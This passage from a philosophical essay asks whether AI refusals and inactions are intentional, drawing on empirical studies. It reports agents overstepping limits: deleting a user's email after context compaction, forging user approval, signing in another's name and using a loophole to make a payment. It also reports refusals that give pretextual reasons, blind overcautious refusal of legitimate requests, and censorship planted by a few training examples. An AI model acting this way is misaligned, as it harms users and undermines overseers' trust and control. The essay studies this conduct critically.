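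An early decision would cast doubt on the reason a system gives later. If the folder assistant had already decided to keep the customer records before the auditor came up in its reasoning, it might have intended to keep them, but the auditor would not be the reason. The system could still have refrained, since Clarke's walker refrains from taking another step without deliberating at all.

### "I can't", "I'm not allowed to" and "I won't"

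Taken literally, "I can't", "I'm not allowed to" and "I won't" make different claims. A person who can't do something is not usually refraining from it, since refraining normally requires the ability to act. A person who obeys a rule against doing it is refraining, and so is a person who simply won't do it. A model's choice of words may not distinguish its refusals in the same way.

The wording of a refusal doesn't reliably show whether a system was unable or unwilling to act. Li and colleagues classified responses that left a harmful request undone and found that 70% gave an ethical reason, 6% cited the model's own rules or guidelines, and only 1% claimed that the model lacked the ability. The rest gave no reason. Many phrases with "can't" in them make no claim about ability. Li and colleagues count "I can't help with content that humiliates or degrades someone" as an ethical refusal and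 a bare "I can't help with that" as giving no reason. A system may also give an ethical reason for not doing something it is unable to do. One GPT assistant called collecting data from a website unethical, but it had no internet access and couldn't have collected the data anyway.

The wording of refusals also depends heavily on how and when a company trained the model. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals, while GPT-4o, an older model, gave no reason in 92% of its refusals. Models that OpenAI and Anthropic released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals. By early 2026, the rate for their new models had fallen to between 0% and 4%, but this does not show that the newer models feel less regret about refusing.

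Li and colleagues distinguish refusals that cite guidelines from those that cite ethics because they place responsibility differently. "My guidelines won't allow me to discuss that" presents the limit as imposed on the model, whereas an ethical refusal presents the model as endorsing it. For a person, this could be the difference between obeying a rule and acting on a conviction, but for a model it is a difference in the text. When a response contained several reasons, Li and colleagues recorded the one closest to the words of refusal. That is a sensible way to classify text, but it can't show which reason had any effect.

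### When length is the excuse

A stated reason is easier to check if it predicts what the model will do with other requests. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) asked several models every two weeks to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social issues. Two of the models, both now old, were GPT-4.1, which refused 3.9% of the requests, and its successor, GPT-5, which refused 1.2%. GPT-4.1 cited the length of the text in 69.8% of its refusals, and GPT-5 did so in 5.2%.

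From August 2025, after each refusal on grounds of length, the researchers cut the page to its first 19,000 characters, about the median for the collection, and asked again. GPT-4.1 repeated some of the shortened pages but refused others, again citing their length, although it had repeated many longer texts. For example, it called repeating the page "Persecution of Uyghurs in China" impractical because of its "extraordinary length and complexity". The page was longer than 97% of the collection, but Dai and colleagues found more than 380 instances in which GPT-4.1 had repeated a longer one.

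The subject of a page seems to have mattered too. GPT-4.1 refused pages about American political figures more than any other category, and pages related to Joe Biden most of all. In a follow-up, the researchers sent it the page "Abortion" 100 times. It openly refused 88 times. The other 12 times, it did not openly refuse but still failed to repeat the text. It never refused the page "Skilled worker" in 100 attempts.

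Dai and colleagues doubt that the stated reason reflects how the model arrives at a refusal. Their evidence justifies the doubt, but it doesn't show that length was irrelevant. The model might have refused a long text on a sensitive subject but accepted a text with only one of those features. The successful retries are also hard to interpret, because cutting a page removes content as well as length, and because GPT-4.1 gave inconsistent responses to the same page for 173 pages in the audit. Sending the full page again as a control would have shown how many retries succeeded because the page was shorter and how many because the model was asked twice.

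### A true reason can be incomplete

A stated reason for a refusal may be true even if removing it would leave the refusal in place. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, gives the example of a family applying for public housing in the United States. Their assets are above the limit and they own a home that would suit them, and either fact is enough to disqualify them. Given the rules and the application, Gemma-4-12B correctly explained that the family's assets were too high. But if the family brought their assets under the limit and reapplied, they would still be turned down because of the home.

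Arunkumar V had 20 models explain denials under seven sets of rules, covering access to computer systems and eligibility for benefits. A program applied the rules, so the study could calculate exactly whether changing the facts an explanation cited could reverse the decision. When a denial had several separate reasons, addressing one of them was almost never enough to reverse it in six of the seven rule sets. Among explanations of such denials that gave at least one reason in full, 37% cited nothing the applicant could change to get a different result. Checking whether the reasons were correct did not identify these failures. Asking the models to name every rule that caused the denial improved the results of every open model with much room for improvement, but denials with four or more separate reasons remained difficult even for strong models.

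These models were explaining a program's decisions, and a model's own refusals may work differently. But any test that removes a stated reason has the same logical problem. If the folder assistant says it is keeping the customer records for the auditor, and still won't delete them once the audit is over, it may have made that reason up. Or it may have had two reasons, such as the audit and a trained reluctance to destroy customer data, and mentioned only one. GPT-4.1's second refusals on grounds of length are ambiguous in the same way. Ward and colleagues faced a version of this problem in defining intention, and solved it by letting a set of outcomes pass the test together. The equivalent for a refusal would be to ask for all the reasons and remove them together.

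### Asking the model afterwards

People can often say later whether they meant to do something. Lindsey tested whether models can too. Lindsey gave a model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but prefilled its response with an unrelated word, such as "bread". In the next turn, Lindsey asked whether the model had meant to say that word or whether it was an accident. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two most capable models in the experiment, typically answered that it was an accident.

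The model could have reached this answer by rereading the conversation and noticing that "bread" didn't fit. To test whether it also consulted its earlier activations, Lindsey used steering to inject the concept of bread into them while the model read the original sentence. Although the text of the conversation stayed the same, the model now often accepted the word as intended, and it could make up an explanation of why bread had come to mind.

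Lindsey repeated this with 50 random pairs of sentences and words, using another model to judge whether each answer disowned the word. Several controls narrowed down the explanation:

- Injecting the concept of a different random word served as a check on whether any disturbance would have the same effect.
- Injecting the right concept later, while the model read the question about whether it had meant the word, did not produce a similar effect.
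- Asking the model to copy out the original sentence tested whether the injection had simply overwritten what it read.

The drop in disowned words was significant only when Lindsey injected the concept in certain layers, and the effect was largest a little over halfway through the model. The timing matters most for the interpretation, because an injection that merely made the model more inclined to talk about bread should also have worked during the later question, and it did not. The result suggests that "I meant to say that" depends partly on what was in the model's activations before the word appeared, so the answer has some grounding, in Lindsey's sense of the term.

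This does not show that the answer is reliable. Lindsey stresses that introspection still usually fails. In a related experiment, Opus 4.1 was asked whether it noticed an injected concept. It detected and named the concept only about 20% of the time, even under the best conditions. The effect in the "bread" experiment was weaker in the other models, except Claude Opus 4.

In this experiment, the experimenter wrote "bread", so the injected concept did not cause the word to appear. The model accepted the word as intended only because it matched something in the earlier activations. Similarly, in Clarke's story of Diana and the chip, Diana's behaviour matches her intention, but the intention does nothing to produce it. If a model's later avowals track only this kind of match, we can't use them to tell whether an intention played the causal role that Clarke and Shepherd require.

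The method would be hard to extend to inaction, because a task left undone contains no unexpected word for the model to accept or disown. Asking the folder assistant the next day whether it meant to leave the customer records would bring the records to its attention, and it could then construct a plausible answer from its earlier work. A comparable experiment would inject a representation of keeping the records into the assistant's activations from the time of the original task, and test whether this made it more likely to describe leaving them as deliberate.

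### Do newer models recognise their own words?

Later work supports part of Lindsey's account but makes models' explicit claims look less trustworthy. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) studied open models, including Llama-3.1-70B, and measured how widely each model spread its probabilities over possible next tokens. A narrower spread means the model is more certain. Post-trained models were more certain when they continued their own text than when they continued another model's. Unlike models without post-training, they also became more certain about the topic of an open-ended response before writing its first word. Prefilling the response with a different topic then made them less certain about what came next.

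This is evidence for something like an advance plan, which Asvin G. and Lindsey call a cached intention. The models could also report when someone else had written part of their response. But these reports relied on a different mechanism from the change in certainty, one that became active only just before the model had to answer. A model's claim about what it meant therefore doesn't simply report the signal that shapes its writing.

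*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer commercial models without changing their activations. The researchers found questions on which a model had a stable preference, such as independent or blockbuster games, and inserted text arguing for the other option. When they later asked Claude Opus 4.5 whether anyone had inserted text, it noticed between 9% and 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never claimed that its own text had been inserted. Under the most effective questioning they tried, it detected 95% of inserted reasoning, so the lower rates partly reflect how they asked.

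The model's statements about the text often did not match what it did next. When the inserted text was the start of its answer, Opus 4.5 disowned the text but still followed it in 28% of cases. In another 12%, it claimed the text as its own but returned to its own preference. Wang and colleagues found that an unfamiliar style mainly affected whether a model disowned the text, while an unfamiliar preference mainly affected whether it returned to its own preference.

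The results were more erratic for long tasks. On a set of software repairs, Claude Opus 4.6 denied having done most of its own successful work. GPT-5.2 was more likely to claim successful repairs as its own than failed ones, whether or not it had written them. Opus 4.5 sometimes relied on hidden formatting tags that the testing software had left in another model's messages, and removing the tags substantially changed its answers. These errors matter for the folder assistant because its tasks also take dozens of steps. If it later says "I left the records on purpose", that answer could depend on whether the whole job looked successful.

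### What a statement adds

How much a statement adds depends on how it is connected to the inaction. Suppose the assistant's reasoning trace contains the sentence "I will keep the records for the auditor", and the assistant deletes the records whenever someone removes that sentence and lets it continue. The sentence is then part of the reason the records are kept, much as an intention would be. This would be true even if the decision began earlier, in activations that made the sentence likely.

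A statement that has no effect on the inaction can still be good evidence if both come from the same internal state. Steering could test this. If changing one earlier signal made the assistant both delete the records and stop saying that it would keep them, the statement would be connected to the inaction in the way that makes a person's statement of intention informative. But if the assistant composed the statement afterwards from its own transcript, an investigator would learn little from it that they couldn't work out by reading the transcript carefully.

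Usually nobody has run these tests, and a user has only the assistant's words. If the assistant mentions the records unprompted and declines to delete them, it has at least registered the instruction. Unlike silence, the refusal shows that the page was not cut off before that line and that the assistant had not lost track of the deletion when it replied. The refusal could still have come from either a decision to keep the records or a trained reflex. The reason the assistant gives does little to settle which, unless someone checks whether the refusal depends on that reason.

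## Can a system keep to a decision not to do something?

A decision not to do something normally stands until the person who made it reconsiders. Bratman's account of intention implies that if the woman with the chocolates decides to have none before dinner, she doesn't need to decide again every time she looks at the box. If she ate one two minutes later without having changed her mind, we might wonder whether she had decided anything.

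Persistence is also useful evidence, because a single non-action that fits an instruction may be chance. Suppose a user forbids bullet points, which the assistant would otherwise use in half of its answers. If the assistant ignored the rule, it would still leave them out of a single answer half the time, but it would leave them out of ten in a row only about once in a thousand tries. A long record means less if the assistant rarely uses bullet points anyway, so we have to compare it with how often the assistant uses them when nobody has forbidden them.

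Refraining throughout a task takes more than refraining once. Suppose the assistant tidying the shared folder decides to keep the customer records for the auditor. Thirty steps later, it is deleting old files to free up space, and the records are among the oldest. If it deletes them, it refrained at first but did not keep to its decision. If keeping to a decision takes a disposition of the kind Shepherd describes, the system's behavior is most informative when something prompts it to do what it decided not to do.

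### Prohibitions over 25 turns

Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, compared prohibitions ("omission constraints") with required actions ("commission constraints") in 4,416 simulated conversations with 12 models. The term "omission constraint" can mislead, since a model that obeys a prohibition omits nothing it ought to do.

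In each conversation, the model helped find out why a web application was malfunctioning. At turn 2, it read a policy file with eight formatting rules that a program could check. Three rules required it to begin every answer with "STATUS:", end with "[AUDIT-OK]" and include an incident number. The other five prohibited bullet points, headings, code blocks, the first person and the word "however". After turn 5, the user mostly told the model to continue. At turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, the user asked for a detailed account of the incident, and Gamage checked that answer against the rules.

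Gamage recorded the results rule by rule for four of the models. The table gives the share of answers that followed a rule, with 30 conversations for almost every figure:

| Model | Rule | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 13 | Turn 16 | Turn 20 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 397B | No bullet points | 60% | 37% | 30% | 27% | 20% | 10% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | Required ending | 47% | 23% | 40% | 40% | 43% | 33% |
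| Mistral Large 3 | No bullet points | 73% | 53% | 37% | 33% | 27% | 20% |
| Mistral Large 3 | Required ending | 100% | 100% | 97% | 93% | 97% | 100% |
| Nemotron 120B | No bullet points | 77% | 43% | 43% | 60% | 50% | 63% |
| Nemotron 120B | Required ending | 43% | 83% | 93% | 80% | 73% | 87% |
| Gemma 4 31B | No bullet points | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Required ending | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

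Qwen and Mistral included the incident number in every answer, even as they used more and more bullet points. Gemma broke none of the eight rules. In a harder version with 20 extra tools, it used bullet points in two of 185 conversations and broke no other rule.

These results support a narrower claim than the paper's title. Most of the decline was in compliance with the ban on bullet points, although Mistral's compliance with the ban on code blocks also fell, from 100% to 53%. All four models kept the other three prohibitions in at least 87% of answers at every depth. Models sometimes failed to follow requirements too, and Qwen left out the required ending more than half the time. Each depth used separate conversations, so the table doesn't show a model gradually abandoning a rule within a single conversation.

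Other research suggests that models follow many kinds of instructions less reliably as conversations get longer. In *StateWise* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B followed 89% of the user's current constraints at the first turn and 65% at the eighth. It also sometimes acted on constraints that the user had withdrawn. This is a different kind of failure, because a decision should last only until someone reconsiders it. In one setting of *SEQUOR* (2026), most models followed fewer than 60% of the user's constraints by turn 50.

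### Why the bullet points came back

Gamage attributes the decline to attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. As a conversation grows, the policy file competes with more text for that influence. A prohibition on bullet points must also override the model's usual way of writing at every step. Context length in tokens predicted failures, and the number of turns did not improve the prediction once length was taken into account.

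Adding the 20 tools lengthened the context by about 10,000 tokens, and Qwen's compliance with the bullet-point rule, measured at turn 5, fell from 60% to 10%. But length may not have been the main cause. For two other models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, Gamage replaced the tool descriptions with equally complicated ones about monitoring equipment. The extra length accounted for only 38% of the decline in Gemini and none of it in Llama. Gamage did not run this test on the models with the clearest decline and could not observe attention directly in any of them, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

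Models may also copy their own earlier answers. An answer that begins with "STATUS:" gives the model an example to follow next time, whereas an answer without bullet points does not draw attention to their absence. Once a model has used bullet points, it has an example of breaking the rule. Gamage acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate this effect from that of weakening attention.

A model may also be more likely to break a ban when it tends more strongly towards the forbidden thing. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B, an older model, questions with an obvious one-word answer and forbade that word, for example by asking for the capital of France without "Paris". The model used the forbidden word in 5% of samples when the word's normal probability was below 0.2, and in 44% when it was 0.8 or higher. This could explain why models obeyed the ban on "however" but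 not the one on bullet points, since detailed incident reports often include lists. It would explain the decline over time only if a longer investigation gave the models more to list.

A prohibition is also harder to check. A model can satisfy the rule about the incident number by writing it once, but it breaks the rule against bullet points if it uses one anywhere. Gamage did not adjust for the length of the reports, so longer ones had more chances to fail.

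Under any of these explanations, a model that used bullet points at turn 25 may still have intended to avoid them. Someone who resolves to stop saying "basically" may manage it for the first ten minutes of a talk and then slip. Following a prohibition doesn't prove an intention either. All of Gamage's conversations included the policy file, so they don't show how often a model would have avoided "however" without being told to. Gemma's record is better evidence that the policy had an effect, because no model would end every answer with "[AUDIT-OK]" by chance.

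Even so, Gemma may not have been keeping to a decision. The policy stayed in its context throughout, so it could have applied the rules anew in each answer without having decided anything at turn 2. A researcher could test this by removing the policy from the context after the model commits to following it, while leaving the commitment in place.

### "Don't think about aquariums"

A system has to represent whatever it deliberately avoids, so it matters how much models can control their representations. Lindsey tested this by telling a model to write a particular sentence and either to think or not to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", while writing it. Lindsey then measured how closely the model's activations matched a pattern associated with aquariums, using the patterns for other unrelated words as a baseline.

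All the models represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. Even when told not to, most still represented it above the baseline. Claude Opus 4.1's representation had returned to the baseline by the final layer, so it had practically no effect on the sentence, while the older Claude 3 models' representation was still above the baseline at that layer.

When Lindsey replaced the command with an incentive, "If you think about aquariums, you will be rewarded", the results were very similar. Lindsey also used control prompts to test whether positive or negative wording near the word was enough to produce the effect. These stated that aquariums do or don't exist, that the user often or doesn't often think about them, or that the model would be rewarded or punished if the user thought about them. The difference between the positive and negative versions of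 these prompts was much smaller or absent. The models therefore seem to respond to what a prompt asks or encourages them to represent, not only to its general tone.

The experiment shows that models have some control over their representations, but not that they can suppress a concept. Both instructions name aquariums, and reading the word probably activates the concept to some degree. The representation might be weaker under "don't think" than under "think" only because "think" leads the model to strengthen it. A weaker representation under "don't think" than after a neutral mention of aquariums would be evidence of active suppression.

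People also find it difficult to suppress a thought, and trying to do so can make it more prominent. The psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues published experiments on this in 1987, in which people tried not to think of a white bear. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) summarises one explanation, which is that people must think of the thing they are avoiding to check that they are avoiding it.

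It is less clear that language models show this rebound. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B tasks such as describing an arctic environment without mentioning white bears. The model never used the forbidden words, compared with 10% of cases when the prompt did not mention them. Probes of the model's activations found that the concept was generally less prominent when forbidden than when requested, but much more prominent than when the prompt left it out. In a full equivalent of the human effect, it would have been more prominent when forbidden than when requested.

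Mann and colleagues reported a rebound in most of the nine open models they tested. However, their main measure compared the probability of a forbidden word soon after the ban with its probability after a long distracting text. Mentioning a word may make it more likely for a while whether or not anyone forbids it, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the ban.

A system can obey most prohibitions while still representing what they forbid. The folder assistant, for example, can represent deleting the customer records and still leave them alone. "Don't think about aquariums" is unusual because it forbids the representation itself. Ramnauth and Scassellati suggest that a model may keep the forbidden concept active to monitor what it writes, but their experiments don't establish whether the representation helps it obey.

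### When the instruction disappears

A long task can produce more text than a model can take in at once. The software then usually replaces the history with a summary, a step called compaction, and the model continues from the summary. If the summary leaves out a prohibition, the model may have no way to recover it.

This happened to Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, in February 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Yue wrote that she had told an agent to suggest emails to delete but "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The agent had obeyed in a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. The agent then lost the instruction and began deleting her email.

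Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the incident with gpt-oss-120b and an inbox of 460 emails. They define a side constraint as an instruction about how to carry out a task that applies until the user revises or withdraws it, or until its scope ends. An intention not to act normally lasts similarly. Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing. The researchers then continued the task from each of 20 summaries in five ways, telling the agent to carry on but never permitting it to delete. It deleted emails in 30 of these 100 sessions, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had omitted the prohibition.

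These 28 sessions resemble forgetting. The agent had left every email alone while the instruction was in its context, so the later deletions are poor evidence that the instruction had never influenced it. The summary could also change the task as well as omit the instruction. In one published example, it changed the task from suggesting deletions to carrying them out.

The prohibition survived in only 25 of the 100 sessions. In 47 others, the agent had lost it and still deleted nothing. Someone who saw only the intact inbox might wrongly credit the agent with following its instruction for the whole task. Restating the prohibition after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In one of the 13, the agent itself wrote something resembling the user's approval and then deleted an email.

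Summaries seem especially likely to drop prohibitions. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined 44 real coding sessions and found that summaries dropped 36.8% of instructions about what not to do or touch, compared with 6.2% of those about what to build. They suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue the task. An agent can also work out much of what it was building from its files, but it can't tell from them which ones it was supposed to leave alone.

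The software can make a prohibition last. Wang and colleagues used a small model to copy lasting instructions into a separate list, then added the list to every summary. More than 90% of the instructions survived, and models followed them in 93% to 96% of tests. Similarly, a person can mean to keep a resolution and still need a note on the refrigerator to remind her of it.

### Remembering the rule and breaking it

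Agents also break prohibitions that they have not lost. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfinished-Bench*, gave 12 open models office tasks that they could complete only by breaking a rule, for example by making a payment that still lacked a signature. The user stated the rule in one version of the tasks, while in another the agent had to find it in an internal document. The researchers also ran each task with and without pressure to finish. The pressure consisted of instructions to see the work through and up to six automated notices if the agent stopped early.

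Without this pressure, the models broke 32.2% of the rules in documents and 4.7% of those the user stated. With it, the rates rose to 43.6% and 8.5%. Forgetting or failing to notice explains few of these violations. Under pressure, 98.3% of the violations of document rules came after the rule had appeared on the agent's screen, and in 89% of a smaller sample the agent had written the rule in its reasoning before acting. It most often cited the user's goal as its reason for going ahead.

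If a person had decided to keep a rule and then did this, we would say that she had changed her mind or given in to pressure. But writing a rule down doesn't establish a decision to keep it. The results are also a reason not to generalise from a good record. Gemma 4 31B, which was so steady in Gamage's conversations, broke document rules in 66% of tasks even without pressure, but broke only 1.5% of the rules that the user stated. A model can keep a rule about bullet points and still finish its work, whereas keeping the rules in these tasks meant leaving the work unfinished.

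The automated notices come closer than a long, uneventful conversation to testing whether a decision lasts, because each one prompts the agent to decide again. In one task, a research grant payment needed two signatures and had only one. With the rule in a document, Gemma 4 12B tried to sign in someone else's name, and the software rejected the attempt. The agent then stopped and reported that the payment was waiting for a signature, which was not clearly restraint, given the failed attempt. After the second notice, it noted that an exception in the procedure covered only payments returned by the bank, and then used the exception to pay anyway.

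When the user stated the same rule, Gemma did not pay, even after six notices. A model could also comply with the rule by doing nothing, and Lee and colleagues caution that some of gpt-oss-20b's apparent compliance came from failing to carry out the task at all. Gemma's six refusals to pay are better evidence of a lasting disposition, because it faced repeated pressure to act. But every notice also included an instruction to reread the user's request, which in this version contained the rule, so Gemma was reminded not to pay each time.

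## Can a disposition created by training make a refusal intentional?

On Shepherd's account of refraining, the intention comes first and produces a disposition. Kevin decides to let his wife sleep, and this decision disposes him not to wake her. In a language model, the order seems to be reversed, because post-training gives the model a tendency to refuse certain requests before any user makes one. If the assistant tidying the shared folder refuses to delete the customer records because of this tendency, the refusal may not involve an intention.

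Shepherd's account doesn't immediately exclude such a refusal, because one refusal can involve two dispositions. Suppose a woman finds a wallet on a train. Her parents raised her to be honest, so she is disposed to decide against taking the cash. Once she decides, she also has a more specific disposition not to take this cash, even that evening, when she is alone with the wallet and short of her rent. Her upbringing explains the general disposition, and her own intention explains the specific one. Training might similarly dispose the assistant to decide against destroying records, and that decision might then keep it from destroying these records for the rest of the job.

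But training could also bypass the decision by linking words like "delete" and "customer" directly to the opening of a refusal. The assistant would then have only the trained disposition and no intention. Both assistants would refuse the same instruction in the same words, so to tell them apart, we need to know what causes each one to refuse or stop refusing.

### Upbringing, habit and the clerk who never bends

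If a disposition created by training could never make a refusal intentional, many human refusals wouldn't be intentional either. Someone who grew up vegetarian and has never thought hard about it still refuses a sausage intentionally. She knows what she is turning down, she could eat it, and she means not to. None of Clarke's five conditions concerns where an intention came from.

Habit is a harder case. A shopper who always says "No thanks, just looking" when a salesperson offers help may say it even on the one day she came in with a question. She said the words on purpose, or nearly so, but she didn't mean to go without help. On all the other days, the same habitual reply expresses exactly what she wants. The difference is whether the habit fits what she believes and wants at the time. If she notices the mismatch, she can correct it ("Actually, yes"), which is a good sign that the habit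 is normally under her control.

So whether a disposition responds to reasons now may matter more than how it began. Suppose the user tells the folder assistant that the customers asked for their records to be erased. An assistant that refused out of concern for the customers should now comply. If it refuses just as before, that concern probably played little part in its original refusal.

An intentional refusal doesn't have to respond to every good reason. A clerk who won't bend a rule for anyone, whatever the hardship, ignores many good reasons but still refuses people intentionally. The clerk would stop applying the rule if the employer withdrew it, which is enough to show that the clerk is following it. A refusal can therefore be both intentional and badly judged, so evidence that a model's refusals are badly judged doesn't settle whether they are intentional.

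Another reply is to accept that the model's disposition came before any intention of its own, and to attribute the intention to the company that trained it. The company intended its model not to do something, and training turned this intention into a disposition. The intention then precedes the disposition, as Shepherd requires, but the two belong to different parties, as they do with Kevin and the wizard. On this reply, the company is the one refraining, and the model is its means of doing so.

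### Helping people get round bad rules

One recent experiment tested whether refusals respond to a particular kind of reason. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, used a language model to write 1,290 requests for help in getting round a rule. Some of the rules were fair, and these cases served as controls. The others had one of four kinds of defect:

- the body that imposed the rule had no authority to do so;
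- the rule was unfair, pointless or out of date;
- somebody was applying a sound rule unfairly, for example by backdating it;
- the user had a compelling reason to be an exception.

The rules came from 19 kinds of authority, including governments, families, employers, landlords and the military. Automated checks removed cases in which a reasonable person could have defended the rule. One of the paper's examples is a housing policy that discriminates against people with families.

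The researchers sent the requests to 18 configurations of models from seven families, including Claude 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4, all current in spring 2026. GPT-5.4 then sorted the responses. A response counted as help only if it gave concrete advice the user could follow to get round the rule. A deflection offered sympathy, general information or a referral to official channels, but the user still couldn't do what they had asked about.

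Models helped in 24.6% of the cases with a defective rule and refused or deflected in the other 75.4%. In the controls, they helped in 4.2% of cases. The researchers also recorded whether a response engaged with the defect, meaning that it treated whether the rule deserved to be obeyed as an open question. Responses did so in 57.5% of the cases with a defective rule, and in 56.5% of those where the model declined. Pattison and colleagues infer that models often recognise that a rule is questionable and refuse anyway, so their capacity for moral reasoning doesn't govern what they do. They call this blind refusal.

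The researchers' figures allow a more direct check of this inference. If 57.5% of all responses and 56.5% of the unhelpful ones engaged with the defect, then about 61% of the helpful ones must have. This means models helped about 26% of the time when they discussed the defect and 23% of the time when they didn't. Discussing it made very little difference, which supports their inference better than the figure they emphasise. But pooling the results can hide a connection within each model. Grok 4 helped in 58% of the cases with a defective rule, far more than the other models, and in 33.5% of the controls. If it often helped without discussing the rule, it would have raised the rate of help among responses that ignored the defect.

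The measure of engagement also counts responses that considered the objection and concluded that the rule was fine. Two human reviewers found that GPT-5.4 classified responses as engaged too readily, although it was reliable when it classified them as not engaged. The share of responses that acknowledged the defect and still declined must therefore be lower than 56.5%, but nobody has measured how much lower.

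Even a model that accepts the defect may have another reason to decline. Suppose a tenant asks how to hide a baby from a landlord who bans children. The model could agree that the ban is unjust but still decline because the family might be evicted if the landlord found out. It would then be refraining, like Zimmerman's man, who recognizes that the crash victims need help but stays by the telephone because his daughter has been kidnapped.

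The data give this possibility some support. GPT-5.4 judged that about 70% of the unhelpful responses invoked a harm separate from breaking the rule, such as physical danger or legal trouble, though Pattison and colleagues think this figure is too high. In *Blind Refusal*, a Philosophy of Computing newsletter about the study, the same team adds that Claude and Gemini often considered how far to trust the person asking. This is sensible, since a model has only the tenant's word for what the landlord's policy says.

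Pattison and colleagues tried to account for one competing reason by marking the requests that called for dangerous knowledge, such as knowledge of fraud or computer security. These made up 57.4% of the cases with a defective rule. Models still declined 59.6% of the time in the remaining cases, so such danger explains only part of the pattern. More of it could be explained by legal trouble for the user and doubts about the story, which the researchers didn't remove.

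The same comparison also provides evidence against complete blindness. In the safer cases, models helped with defective rules 33.3 percentage points more often than with sound ones. Where the request called for dangerous knowledge, the gap was only 9.2 points. We would expect this if models weighed several considerations and danger usually outweighed the rest. However, a crude trigger for dangerous content could produce the same result by causing a refusal before the rule's fairness could affect the response. The controls also used different stories rather than the same stories without the defect, so some of the gap may come from how sympathetic the users sounded. A more informative test would use four versions of each story, with the defect, the danger, both, or neither, to see which changes affected the model's response.

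The five configurations of GPT-5.4 helped with between 7.7% and 10.8% of the defective rules, and letting the model reason first made almost no difference (9.7% with reasoning, 9.9% without). Of the models tested, GPT-5.4 is the most likely to have a fixed disposition that the merits of a case can't shift, if any of them does. Pattison and colleagues cite the philosopher Raphaël Millière, who argued in 2025 that current training produces "shallow behavioral dispositions" without a real capacity to deliberate about norms. They want developers to aim for what the newsletter calls "normative competence", the ability to understand which expectations are appropriate.

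Refraining requires much less than normative competence. The clerk who never bends a rule has little or no such competence, but still turns people away intentionally. It would count against intention in GPT-5.4 if nothing relevant could change its refusal, including the news that the landlord had dropped the ban. Pattison and colleagues didn't test whether anything could.

### DeepSeek's silences

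Older audits of the Chinese company DeepSeek describe refusals that show even less sign of weighing. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) studied R1, a reasoning model DeepSeek released in early 2025. They collected about 10,030 English questions that R1 would not properly answer, all on subjects that are politically sensitive in China, and left out any that at least one of three other companies' models flagged as harmful.

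R1 normally writes a reasoning trace before it answers, but on these questions it left the trace empty. It then refused outright in 2.7% of cases and gave a stock answer praising China or its official position in the other 97.3%. For example, when asked about the historical background to Taiwan's independence movement, R1 wrote that Taiwan had been part of China since ancient times, and that it looked forward to reunification. Such an answer leaves the user's question unanswered, even though it isn't a refusal in form.

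A model can lean towards a decision before it writes a word, so an empty trace doesn't prove that it decided nothing. But an empty trace does remove one place where an investigator might have found the withheld answer. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, looked more closely at how empty traces relate to refusals in DeepSeek-R1-70B, a smaller model built on Meta's Llama. The trace was empty in 96% of its refusals, but only 60% of the responses with an empty trace were refusals. The rest included short answers to harmless questions and longer answers that agreed with the Chinese government. When the researchers forced the trace to be empty on 100 harmless questions, the model refused three of them, including one about types of tea. Skipping the reasoning therefore isn't enough to cause a refusal, though it might contribute to one when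 the subject is sensitive, which this test didn't cover.

Naseh and colleagues also translated all the questions and asked R1 again. It censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81.3% in Korean and 61.2% in Farsi. If R1 had a reason not to discuss Tiananmen Square, that reason should apply in Farsi too. The researchers suggest that the pattern may reflect how much attention each language received in training. We would expect such a pattern from a disposition tied to particular kinds of text.

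DeepSeek's other models censored fewer of the same English questions. V3, the general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, censored about 13%. None of the six smaller models that DeepSeek made by distillation (training one model on another's outputs) censored more than 0.3%. The comparison exaggerates the differences, because the researchers chose questions that R1 had failed to answer. Rager and colleagues searched for political refusals in the Llama-based model and found them, although Naseh and colleagues had found almost none in what appears to be the same model.

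A small amount of training can create such a disposition. Naseh and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, on 1,000 examples of ordinary reasoning mixed with a few of R1's censored responses about Taiwan. Thirty censored responses were enough to make it censor 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. When the added examples were identically worded outright refusals, ten produced a censorship rate of 98.5%. The censorship spread to other sensitive subjects, and with more examples the model also began to skip its reasoning on unrelated science questions.

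Ten copies of the same sentence can't teach a model why it should avoid a subject. The model might have supplied a reason itself, since it had presumably read a lot about Taiwan and censorship. But the response spread to science questions, which suggests that the model had learned a way of responding and was applying it too widely, like the shopper who says "just looking" when she needs help.

A different audit found answers that look more like withholding. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, prompted R1 in Mandarin on 646 topics, each taken from an archive of articles that the Chinese authorities had suppressed. This time R1 nearly always wrote a reasoning trace. For 72 of the topics (11.1%), the trace contained keywords from the prompt but the answer contained none of them. This happened with none of the 20 comparison topics, such as the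 Nobel Prize in Physics or global warming.

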